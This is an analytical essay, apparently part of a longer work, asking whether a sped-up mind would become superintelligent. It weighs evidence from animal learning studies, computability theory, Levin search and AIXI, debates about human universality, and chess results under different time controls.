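*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) restates Walsh's argument more strongly, as the claim that no increase in speed would let a dog beat a decent human chess player. It offers two replies. The first is that an AI might develop powerful mental representations that would let it surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as its speed. This may be true, but it concedes that speed alone is not enough, unless the AI gets those representations just by thinking for longer. The second is that brain emulation would give us machines with human abilities. This answers anyone who uses the dog to argue that computers can't reach human level, but it doesn't show that a sped-up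 emulation would become any cleverer than the person it copied.

### A thousand names

An experimenter can't give an animal a thousand years to learn, but can give it much more training than usual and see whether it keeps improving. The best-known case is a Border collie called Chaser. Pilley and Reid trained her for four to five hours a day over three years (*Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, 2010). They taught her the names of one or two toys a day, and counted a name as learned when she had picked the right toy out of eight, eight times in a row. By the end she knew 1,022 names. In monthly tests she fetched toys from another room, where she could not see her trainer, and never got fewer than 18 out of 20 right.

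Her learning did not slow down. Pilley and Reid stopped teaching her new names because they no longer had time, and they did not know how many she could have learned. A million-fold speed-up would cut her roughly 5,000 hours of training to about 18 seconds. If she had continued at the same rate for a thousand years, she would have learned about 340,000 names, far more words than most people know.

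She probably could not have kept up that rate, because she had to rehearse old names as well as learn new ones. By the end of training, her monthly review of all her toys took two weeks of sessions. If rehearsal grew in proportion to the number of names, it would eventually leave no time for new ones. Another thousand names also would not bring her much closer to a different kind of achievement, which is a bigger problem for the argument from speed.

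Chaser learned more than a list of names. Pilley and Reid combined three commands (to take an object, paw it or nose it) with three toys she had never used with those commands, and she got all 14 trials right. She therefore understood that a name referred to an object, whatever the command. She also learned "toy", "ball" and "Frisbee" as words for categories.

Research suggests that Chaser was very unusual, although Scientific American's earlier *Behind the Scenes* quotes the view that she was "not special" and that anyone's dog is smarter than its owner thinks. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021) had owners spend three months trying to teach their dogs the names of two toys. Of 34 dogs with no previous training in names, only one succeeded. In the first month, these 34 dogs chose the right toy 54 percent of the time on average,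 when guessing would have given 50 percent. All six dogs that already knew many toy names passed, and they learned about seven more a month. Most of their owners had not set out to teach them names, and the dogs had picked them up during play.

Puppies did no better than adult dogs. The untrained dogs were eager to fetch toys throughout, so lack of interest doesn't explain the result. However, the training lasted only three months, and Fugazza and colleagues accept that longer training or a different method might have worked better. A five-year search described in *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* found only 41 dogs that could learn names, many of which had reportedly learned more than 100. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021) gave six of these dogs a week to learn 12 new names. The dogs typically managed it, and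 they still remembered names after two months. Differences between individual dogs seem to matter much more in learning names than hours of practice.

### Longer sentences, larger numbers

Language training in apes gives the clearest example of progress levelling off. A chimpanzee called Nim lived from the age of two weeks in a home where people raised him using sign language. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, report that he learned 125 signs before he was four. In about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, and the variety of combinations kept growing. But the average length of his utterances stayed at roughly one and a half signs for 19 months, while the average for children who had started at the same length grew steadily.

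Nim sometimes produced long strings of signs, including one of 16, but they mostly repeated a few signs. His most common four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink". Video recordings showed that most of his signing followed a prompt from his teacher. Terrace later argued in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* that chimpanzees can't even learn words, because they use signs to ask for rewards and never just to name things.

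Other apes have done better at understanding language. Researchers gave the bonobo Kanzi 660 spoken commands, including 20 pairs in which only the word order showed what to do, such as pouring Coke into lemonade or lemonade into Coke. They judged that he carried out 31 of these 40 commands correctly. The psychologist Clive Wynne thought the scoring too generous, but Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, found that Kanzi did far better than chance, getting both commands right in 14 of the 20 pairs. So apes can learn some grammar, although the language they produce is very limited.

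The way animals learn numbers shows more precisely what extra time might not give them. Children take years to learn what "one", "two", "three" and "four" mean. They then realise that each number in the counting sequence is one more than the last, and they can work out the larger numbers without further teaching. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* explains that other animals did not find this shortcut, and learning five or six did not make seven any easier. If an animal that learns this way ran a million times faster, it could learn a million times as many numbers in a day, but it would still have to learn each one separately.

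A parrot named Alex seems to have learned a general rule about numbers. He already knew the numbers up to six when his trainers taught him the numerals 7 and 8 and their place in the order, without showing him any sets of objects. According to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, he worked out how many objects each numeral stood for, as young children do. This makes it harder to claim that animals can never learn a general rule, though inferring two more numbers is still a long way from arithmetic.

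Long training can also perfect a skill. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes six chimpanzees that already knew the order of the numerals from 1 to 9 and learned, over three years and eight months, to touch numerals up to 19 in ascending order. One of them, Pal, reached 100 percent accuracy. The task tested only the order of the numerals, not the quantities they stand for. Whether animals' gains level off therefore depends on what we measure. Vocabulary and accuracy can improve for as long as training continues, while Nim's sentences stopped getting longer within a few years.

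### Ten seconds of memory

Some researchers think that the way animals remember things limits them. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed two bonobos, one of them Kanzi, a coloured square. Either immediately or after a delay, the bonobos had to pick the same colour from two squares. With no delay, they were right 85 and 88 percent of the time. This fell to just over 70 percent after two seconds, and after ten seconds they were close to guessing.

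A second experiment tested memory for order. Four bonobos saw two colours one after the other and had to press one button for a particular sequence, such as blue then yellow, and a different button for any other. After about 2,370 trials each, their average performance was still close to chance. Five students learned the same task in about 22 trials. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) had reported similar errors, some of which persisted after thousands of trials, in 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals.

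An animal that can't reliably remember what came first will struggle with anything that depends on order, such as a sentence or a plan. Running it faster would not help, because it would also forget faster. A bonobo sped up a million times would forget the colour in ten millionths of a second, after doing only as much thinking as an ordinary bonobo does in ten seconds. If an animal can continue a train of thought only while it remembers the beginning, speeding up its whole mind would not let it think through any more steps.

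Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) question whether memory is the problem. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, they argue that the bonobos' task was arbitrary, and that animals may not realise they should attend to order. They designed a version that made physical sense. An experimenter dropped a paper towel and a reward into a tube, and the reward stayed within reach only if the towel went in first to block its fall. One chimpanzee learned this after 324 trials. When the researchers removed the causal connection, children found the task difficult until the age of 10 or 11, so even people may need years of experience to find such tasks easy.

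Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, reply that the monkeys never got past training, and that no chimpanzee succeeded within the planned 300 trials. Both sides agree that people learn these tasks much faster, but the reason matters for a sped-up animal. A million-fold speed-up makes the difference trivial if a chimpanzee needs only a few hundred more trials, but if its memory doesn't store the order at all, it could train for a thousand years without learning.

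### Dogs have had more than a thousand years

Lind and colleagues suggest that memory for sequences may be one reason why people, unlike other animals, have culture on a large scale. People don't have to rediscover fire or arithmetic, because earlier generations have passed them on. Dogs have lived alongside people for at least 15,000 years, and the some 700 million dogs alive now together live through a thousand dog-years in less than a minute. If dogs could build on what other dogs had learned, all this experience should have produced some accumulated knowledge.

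Some animals do build on what others have learned. In 2017 the biologists Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs, repeatedly replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. Over five such generations the routes home became more direct, and they ended up better than those of single birds or fixed pairs that had made as many flights. Those birds had settled on a route and stopped improving. Extra time was more useful when new learners kept arriving, and a single sped-up mind would have no new learners. But a route home can't get better than a straight line, so this kind of improvement soon runs out.

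### Evolution changed the minds

An obvious objection is that people descend from animals much less intelligent than dogs, so time did eventually turn animal minds into human ones. The last common ancestor of dogs and people lived roughly 90 million years ago, and at a million-fold speed-up, that much time would pass in 90 years.

But humans evolved through selection over many generations, not through one animal thinking for a long time. Offspring differed slightly from their parents, sometimes in how their brains grew, and those that did better left more descendants. Over time, this changed the brains themselves. A single dog's mind running for 90 million subjective years would have no offspring and go through no selection. It could learn, but only in the ways a dog's brain allows. Even with evolution, time did not guarantee the result, since the ancestors of today's dogs have had exactly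 as much time since that common ancestor as ours have, and they did not become human.

Vinge's rewired dog is closer to what evolution did, but how much rewiring a dog would need is unclear. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* considers whether people and animals might learn sequences differently because evolution has tuned the same learning mechanisms in different ways. If so, a fairly small change might make a large difference. Breeding may already have had some effect, since all seven successful dogs in Fugazza and colleagues' study were Border collies, although most of the untrained Border collies failed.

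A fast mind that did not understand how to design a better one might still improve itself by evolution. It could make many copies of itself, change each at random, keep the best and repeat. It would need a good test of which copies were better, but no deep insight. A dog could not set this up, but a person with an emulated brain to experiment on probably could. The process might take a huge amount of time and computing power. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, so repeating that much evolution a million times faster would take six or seven years, with thousands of brains running at once. At 200 times human speed, it would take more than 30,000 years. Deliberate selection could be much quicker than natural selection, but most random changes to a working brain would presumably damage it.

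### Are people past the threshold?

The example of the dog gives us good reason to think that speed is not sufficient from every starting point. If speed could turn any mind into a superintelligence, it would work for dogs, and nothing in the animal evidence suggests that it would. But the argument from speed is about human-level minds, and people differ from dogs in seemingly relevant ways. People can state the problem of how to build a better mind, write down what they have tried, and learn general rules that apply to cases they have never seen. There may be a threshold of ability above which more time leads to open-ended progress, with dogs below it and people above, but we can't determine from the thought experiment whether such a threshold exists.

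People also have abilities that practice doesn't reliably produce. Fugazza and colleagues compare their gifted dogs to people with absolute pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing another for reference. Perhaps fewer than one person in 10,000 can do this, and most musicians never learn to, even after tens of thousands of hours of practice. Musicians can manage without absolute pitch, but designing a much better mind might require some ability that every human lacks. If so, a sped-up person would be in the same position as the dog.

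Walsh argues in his book that if there is a threshold of intelligence at which machines begin to improve themselves without limit, it is probably at or above the human level. If it were lower, people could probably already start the process by simulating a machine at that level and using it to build a smarter one. He adds that the threshold might be too high for us ever to build a machine that reached it. His argument assumes that a mind past the threshold would make quick and obvious progress. People might instead be past it and improving minds slowly, over centuries, because they think at ordinary speed and have only worked on the problem since the middle of the twentieth century. In that case, although a sped-up dog would never start the work, a sped-up person could finish it much sooner.

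## Could any mind become superintelligent in principle, given enough speed?

Computers have a threshold like the one Walsh considered for minds. Above a fairly low level of complexity, any computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory. If minds work the same way, a slow or simple mind might need only time to become superintelligent.

The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 imagined a machine that works on an endless paper tape of squares, with one symbol in each square. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of rules determines what it does next. One rule might be that if the machine is in state 3 and reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square left and goes into state 7. The machine continues until it reaches an instruction to stop. Different tables of rules let it do different tasks, such as adding numbers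 or putting names in alphabetical order.

Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can simulate any other Turing machine. It starts with a coded description of the other machine on its tape and simulates that machine step by step. It can do this with very few rules. The one used in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) has 15 states and two symbols, so 30 rules cover every case. An ordinary computer is also universal, except that its memory is finite.

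According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following exact instructions. The thesis isn't a theorem, because "following exact instructions" is an informal idea, but the standard attempts to make it precise have all led to the same set of procedures. According to a stronger version, a Turing machine could simulate any physical process, including a working brain. Hutter assumes this stronger version when he discusses the intelligence explosion.

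### Twenty poodles

In *Genius dogs*, the message that prompted Sandberg's remark about uploaded dogs, Bostrom (1997) argued that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. Whatever a superintelligence does is presumably a computation, so a person could carry it out by hand, and a fast enough person could do so quickly. Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise, perhaps consisting of a rough plan for a neural network and a simple learning rule.

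He thought that even dogs would be enough. In his scheme, a trainer spends a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, using coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers then upload the dogs' brains to a planet-sized computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. The instructions are on one side of the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. Every dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, but they won't all do so at once, so the majority response counts as the output. Any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape could be a universal intelligence algorithm or an emulation of a human genius.

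Training the dogs is perhaps the most realistic part. A machine with 30 rules has only 30 combinations of state and symbol to recognise, and the Border collie Chaser learned more than a thousand names. The vote would also work if the dogs made their mistakes independently. If each dog were right nine times out of ten, a majority of the twenty would be wrong only about once in 1.4 million steps.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a similar vote to get reliable work out of unreliable language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing. The researchers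 sampled answers for each move until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Their system made every move correctly, and fairly small models were good enough. But the researchers had decided in advance how to divide the puzzle into steps, so the models, like the poodles, only had to carry out a procedure that somebody else had worked out.

Mistakes are therefore manageable, but the amount of work is not. Yudkowsky estimates that a human brain has about 10<sup>16</sup> synaptic events a second. A person working through one event each second would need about 300 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity, or about 300 years at a million-fold speed-up. A real Turing machine would be even slower, because it handles one symbol at a time and has to move along its tape to reach the next one it needs.

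### Whose intelligence would it be?

The computer running this fast person would do about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, enough to run a million programs the size of a brain at normal speed. It would make much more sense to run the superintelligent program directly, as the programmer Hal Finney (1997) objected on the same list. Bostrom had assumed that such a program already existed, but Finney thought the interesting question was how hard it would be to create one.

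Finney also denied that the person or the dogs would be superintelligent. He held that the intelligence would belong to a new entity that came into being. Yudkowsky made the same point in his reply, writing that "it's the program that's intelligent or not", whoever carries out the steps. Sandberg compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either.

All three were drawing on replies to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person never learns what any of the Chinese means. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person does not. Bostrom, who had posted the idea of the dogs to start a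 discussion, agreed the next day that only the whole system of dogs would be superintelligent, and that building it would be useless.

In 2013 Yudkowsky used this distinction to explain why we can infer so little about what a mind can think from its universality. Many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. If one of them never died or got bored, they could use an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann, who understood it very well. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because nothing in their own brain would represent its ideas in a usable way. Yudkowsky added that an immortal mouse would also pass the threshold of universality, as most complex systems do.

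Lewandowski and colleagues found an even less intelligent example. They proved that an untrained language model, which is a network of random numbers that produces gibberish, is universal. Their proof uses a Lag system, a simple kind of universal computer that at each step reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and moves forward by one symbol. They chose a system with 1,857 rules and trained other networks to translate its symbols into inputs for the random model, which they left unchanged. The model then carried out every rule correctly. Llama 4, a trained model, needed only the right prompt to do the same. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini had already reached a similar result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024).

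On this account, training makes a model easier to program but doesn't add to the programs it could run in principle. Universality can't explain why one model does useful research and another writes gibberish, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between people and dogs either.

For the argument from speed, it doesn't matter much whether the fast person or the program they run counts as intelligent. If a fast person wrote and ran a superintelligent program, a superintelligence would exist, which is all that Bostrom's idea of indirect reach requires. But the person would have to write the program. Finney asked whether someone sped up a million times would be superintelligent just by applying "his own native reasoning powers". Bostrom answered yes, provided that somebody had already taught the person a universal intelligence algorithm. That answer leaves open whether the person could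 have found the algorithm alone.

### A week's teaching

Bostrom also hypothesized that a person of normal intelligence who knows basic programming could program a superintelligence after less than a week of teaching, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. He thought the necessary algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. If nobody had done so yet, he thought this was because the algorithm would be too inefficient to be useful in practice.

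Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, thought people already had such an algorithm, which was to try many things, see what works best, and repeat. Evolution had produced human brains this way. Bostrom then noticed a gap in his own hypothesis. A computer can search through huge numbers of programs only if it can test automatically which ones are intelligent. With an ordinary IQ test, the search would produce a program that could only answer that test's questions. Sandberg agreed that a good test would be hard to find and wrote, "It seems to take AI to recognize AI". Programs could compete against one another instead, but he expected that to produce intelligence that worked only in their own simulated world.

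Later progress supports part of the hypothesis. Backpropagation, one of the learning rules Bostrom mentioned, is now the standard way to train neural networks and can be described on a page. Developers first train language models to predict text that people have written, which is a test that is fairly hard to cheat. But this text contains the results of centuries of human thought, and researchers needed decades of experiments to find designs that learned well from it. The programmer in Bostrom's hypothesis could skip those decades only because the teacher already knew what worked.

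Someone without a teacher might repeat evolution by brute force. Finney discussed an estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler that simulating every animal brain since the first appeared, about 570 million years ago, would take 10<sup>38</sup> computer instructions. Drexler imagined a factory-sized computer, built with molecular technology, that could do this in two years. The computer that runs a person at a million times normal speed would need about 300 million years to do the same.

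Finney objected that brains evolve only in response to their surroundings, so the simulation would also need bodies, trees and rivers. He thought this might multiply the work by ten thousand or more. Bostrom expected simulating the surroundings to need much less computation than simulating the brains. But he granted that a complete rerun of evolution might still not produce intelligence. There may be about 10<sup>18</sup> habitable planets, and as far as we know intelligent life has evolved on only one.

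### The cost of searching blindly

Suppose the fast mind has a reliable test but no idea what the right program looks like, so it tries every program. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin found an efficient way to do this. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts his explanation with two programs, either of which might solve a problem. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed and stop as soon as one gives a correct answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the better program alone.

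Levin's universal search extends this to all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal shares of the time. A program that is *L* bits long gets a fraction 2<sup>−*L*</sup> of it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the resulting cost. If the fastest program that solves the problem is *L* bits long, and running it and checking its answer takes a time *t*, the whole search takes up to about

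$$T = 2^{L+1}\,t$$

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, and so doubles the time needed to try them all. Twenty doublings multiply that time by 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, so a mind a million times faster can find programs only about 20 bits longer in the same calendar time. The table shows how long it would take to try every program of a given length if each trial took one subjective second.

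| Length of program | Number of programs | Time at ordinary speed | Time at a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 billion years | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years |

The fast mind would need nearly three million times the age of the universe to find a program 100 bits long, which is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Nobody knows how long the shortest superintelligent program is, but it is probably longer than that, since even a short note usually has more than twelve characters.

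One second per trial is also optimistic. Levin's method works well only if checking an answer is quick, and a fair test of whether a program is superintelligent might take days. Hutter later devised a search that doesn't need to check answers in this way, but it needs an even larger fixed amount of computation at the start.

However, researchers use what they know to guide their search. *The New AI*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives a more general form of Levin's result, in which the search time is the running time of the right program divided by the probability the searcher first assigned to it. A searcher who knows enough to consider the right program a million times more likely saves as much time as one who thinks a million times faster. Twenty insights that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities would be enough to save that much time.

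A search is also much faster if the searcher can find the program in parts. Suppose a 100-bit program has five parts of 20 bits each, and we can test each part separately. Then about five million trials are enough, instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. An ordinary person trying one a second would need two months, and the fast mind would need five seconds. Speed therefore helps a great deal if a mind can tell when it has part of the answer, but hardly at all otherwise. A dog would not recognise part of a design for a better brain. A person might, but it is unclear how often.

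### The ideal agent

Hutter has already written down one such program, AIXI, which is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it has observed, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It then works out what each program predicts for every course of action, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can be more intelligent than AIXI by Hutter's measure, which is an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

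The formula for AIXI takes only a few lines, and a good student could learn it in a day. With infinite computation, the student could run AIXI and get the best possible answer to any question about what to do, so in that sense unlimited speed would be enough for superintelligence.

But the speed would have to be unlimited. Some of the programs AIXI considers run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. No computer with finite speed, however high, can therefore be guaranteed to make even one of AIXI's decisions exactly. Hutter also defined a version that any computer could run in principle, which considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. The computation needed for each decision doubles with every bit added to the length limit, so a million-fold speed-up again allows about 20 more bits.

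Games show the same difference between unlimited and very high speed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, and a person checking one a second could get through them all in about three days. Hutter observes that chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every line of play to the end. Anyone who knows the rules could learn this method, but chess has more than 10<sup>44</sup> possible positions. At a million positions a second, it would take over 10<sup>30</sup> years to look at each position once. Good chess players, human and machine, need a way to judge positions without following them to the end, and the perfect strategy doesn't provide one.

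### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that people can already understand anything that any other mind could understand. He calls people universal explainers. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the book at length.

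Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits it only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both, as they already do with pencil and paper. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch added that even a specialised part of the brain, such as one for mathematical insight, could only be another computer, and that an artificial device could do the same job. He also argues that if something had an explanation people could never grasp, however much hardware they added, the world would not be explicable. He considers believing in such an explanation equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

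The science-fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view. His novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) mentions a "General Intelligence Theorem", which Yudkowsky describes as the claim that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. People in the novel run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan compares minds to computers. He says his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that people could likewise understand billion-year-old aliens, given "enough patience, and a very large notebook".

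If Deutsch and Egan are right, premise 3 of the argument from speed is probably true, because a person with enough time could understand how to build the best possible mind. But the conclusion would be less interesting, since that mind would differ from a person only in speed, memory and knowledge, not in having a superior kind of thinking.

The analogy with computers is weaker than it looks. One reader of Egan's interview pointed out that two chess programs on the same computer can differ by 400 rating points. The computer can run either one, but running the weaker program for longer doesn't turn it into the stronger one. Similarly, a contributor to the discussion of Deutsch's book argues that as a young child he could have learned every operation needed to work through some advanced physics on paper, but with no idea why he was doing it. If he forgot a step, he couldn't have worked it out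 again.

Deutsch's case depends mainly on explanations, because he does not claim that running a program is the same as understanding it. Here the comparison with the supernatural seems unfair. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and something might likewise have a natural explanation that is too large or too strange for a human brain. Deutsch would reply that chimpanzees can't explain anything at all and that people reached universality in a single jump, but this is the claim in dispute.

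Patel tested the claim against differences between people. He said that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had severe brain defects. He thought the rest lacked the right software, including the habits and interests of an intellectual culture, and compared them to someone who will never want to learn Chinese enough to do the work. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart still have very similar IQ scores, which would be surprising if culture explained the differences. Deutsch suggested that parents might treat such twins alike because of some unidentified trait. This is possible, but it makes his theory very hard to test.

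Chess endgames offer another test. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some wins take more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can check that each move is legal, but they can't explain the purpose of most of them. There may be an explanation that human players can't see, as Rees would expect, or there may be none beyond the calculation itself, in which case even a better mind would have nothing more to understand.

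Yudkowsky thinks people are past some important thresholds but suspects that others remain. He suggests that one is the ability to rewrite one's own code and so create new ways of representing any problem one meets. A mind that could do this quickly would be far more general than ours. He concedes that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within human understanding, but says this is weak evidence because we would hardly expect to imagine technologies that weren't.

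The same disagreement became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. His claim goes further than the theory of computation, which shows that such a machine could run any program, but not that it could learn the right one in a reasonable time.

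Deutsch's position here is closer to Finney's than it first appears. Deutsch argued that no AI could exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine, in a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker objected that this was true only in theory. Deutsch agreed, and said that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge. Once computers are large enough, he said, the real problem is "creating the knowledge to write the program".

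He told Patel that even an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, but that installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons. The ape could not make those changes by thinking, however fast it thought. An emulated person could edit their own brain, but would still have to discover which changes to make.

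## Does more time to think make up for less ability?

In an online debate in June 1996, Finney argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He repeated the claim in 1997 and described a possible test, in which an average person would have unlimited time to solve hard puzzles from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs. He thought it might be hard to prevent cheating.

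Einstein took eight years to work out general relativity, from his first idea in 1907 to the finished theory in November 1915. A version from 1913 explained less than half of a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Running a million times faster, he could have done those eight years of thinking in about four minutes. But many other physicists had the same eight years and did not find the theory. Finney claims that an average person would not find it in any number of years. If designing a better mind is a discovery of this kind, speeding up an average person would not be enough.

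### Puzzles without a time limit

Psychologists have come fairly close to running Finney's test. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices has 36 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing, which the test-taker picks from eight options. In 1985 Steven Paul reported that 300 students at the University of California, Berkeley, who took the test with no time limit, got about 27 right on average. These students were well above average in ability, and they still missed about a quarter of the puzzles. However, they stopped when they felt they had finished. If they had returned to the puzzles they had missed every day for a year, they might have solved a few more.

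In 2006 Ronald Hamel and Verena Schmittmann compared students' scores on this test under a 20-minute limit with their scores under no limit. The correlation was about 0.75, where 1 would mean that the time limit made no difference to how the students ranked. So hurrying puts some people at a disadvantage, but mostly the same people do well with or without a time limit.

Perhaps cleverer people are just faster, in which case speeding up a brain would make it cleverer. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, measured the reaction times of 2,196 people in the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In a simple task, people pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen, and in a second task they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit they saw. They also took a ten-minute intelligence test with 65 questions.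 Faster people scored higher. Depending on age, the correlation was between −0.27 and −0.32 for the simple task and between −0.44 and −0.53 for the four-button task. At most, reaction time accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in scores. The test's time limit might have inflated the correlation, but in 1985 Philip Vernon and two colleagues found that reaction times predicted scores on untimed tests about as well as on timed ones.

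Whatever makes a brain work well probably makes it both quicker and cleverer, so these correlations don't measure the effect of speeding someone up. An emulation running on faster hardware would get only the quickness. The 30-year-olds took 539 thousandths of a second on average to press the right one of four buttons, with a standard deviation of 72, so someone one standard deviation faster than average was only about 15 percent faster and could expect to score about 7 IQ points higher. If the speed caused the higher score, and each further 15 percent did the same, a million-fold speed-up would add more than 600 IQ points, which is meaningless.

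### Fast and slow chess

Chess is better for measuring the value of thinking time, because people play it at many speeds and rate the results on a common scale. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points higher than their opponent can expect to score 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead raises the expected score to 76 percent, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91 percent.

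The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimates chess ratings from the quality of a player's moves, as judged by strong chess programs. His preliminary figures in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) show that elite players with about a quarter of the normal time play 200 to 210 points worse, so each doubling of thinking time in that range adds about 100 points. With ten minutes less than that, they play 280 to 290 points worse. But Regan also agrees with another chess master's estimate that cutting the normal time by 25 to 30 percent lowers play by only about 30 points, or roughly 65 per doubling. Extra time seems to help less the more of it a player already has. The effect also varies between players. The world champion Magnus Carlsen played no worse in the fast games that decided his 2016 and 2018 title matches, although there were only a few of them.

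If every doubling of thinking time added 100 rating points, a club player rated 1800 could play at 2800, close to Carlsen's level, by taking about a thousand times as long. A move that normally takes three minutes would take two days. A million-fold speed-up would make this easy. But the gains shrink with each doubling, so the player would need much more time than that, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

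Much of chess skill seems to need hardly any time, apparently because strong players see good moves almost at once. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied tournaments that gave each player five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the usual time. Results in these games accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings.

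Stronger chess players also benefit more from extra time when both players get it. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that differences in rating between players predict results less well as time limits get tighter, both in online games and in world championship matches. This doesn't refute the argument from speed, which gives the extra time only to the fast mind, but it does mean that a weaker mind would need more time than a stronger one to improve by the same amount.

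### Search in chess and Hex

A chess program given more time examines more positions. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports a 2016 experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller had the program Komodo 9.3 play itself, giving one side twice as much time as the other. He ran 3,000 games at each of eight speeds.

| Time per side, in seconds | Elo gained by doubling | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
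| 10 to 20 | 144 | 49% |
| 20 to 40 | 133 | 54% |
| 40 to 80 | 112 | 58% |
| 80 to 160 | 101 | 63% |
| 160 to 320 | 93 | 65% |
| 320 to 640 | 73 | 70% |
| 640 to 1,280 | 59 | 73% |
| 1,280 to 2,560 | 51 | 77% |

Komodo gained 766 points from having 256 times as much time. Each doubling added about 14 percent less than the one before. If that continued, no number of further doublings would add more than about 320 points in total. Some of this decline is due to chess rather than Komodo, because games between very strong players mostly end in draws, which leaves a nearly perfect player little room to show any improvement.

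In chess, a moderate amount of extra time to think makes up for nearly ten years of improvements to the software. Computer Chess Index (2026) compares versions of the program Stockfish. The version from January 2026 is 521 points stronger than the one from November 2016 when each side has eight seconds, and 348 points stronger when each side has a minute. If the old version gained as much from each doubling of its time as Komodo did, it would need about 16 times as long to think to draw level in either case. The true figure is probably higher, because matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate how much extra time helps against other opponents.

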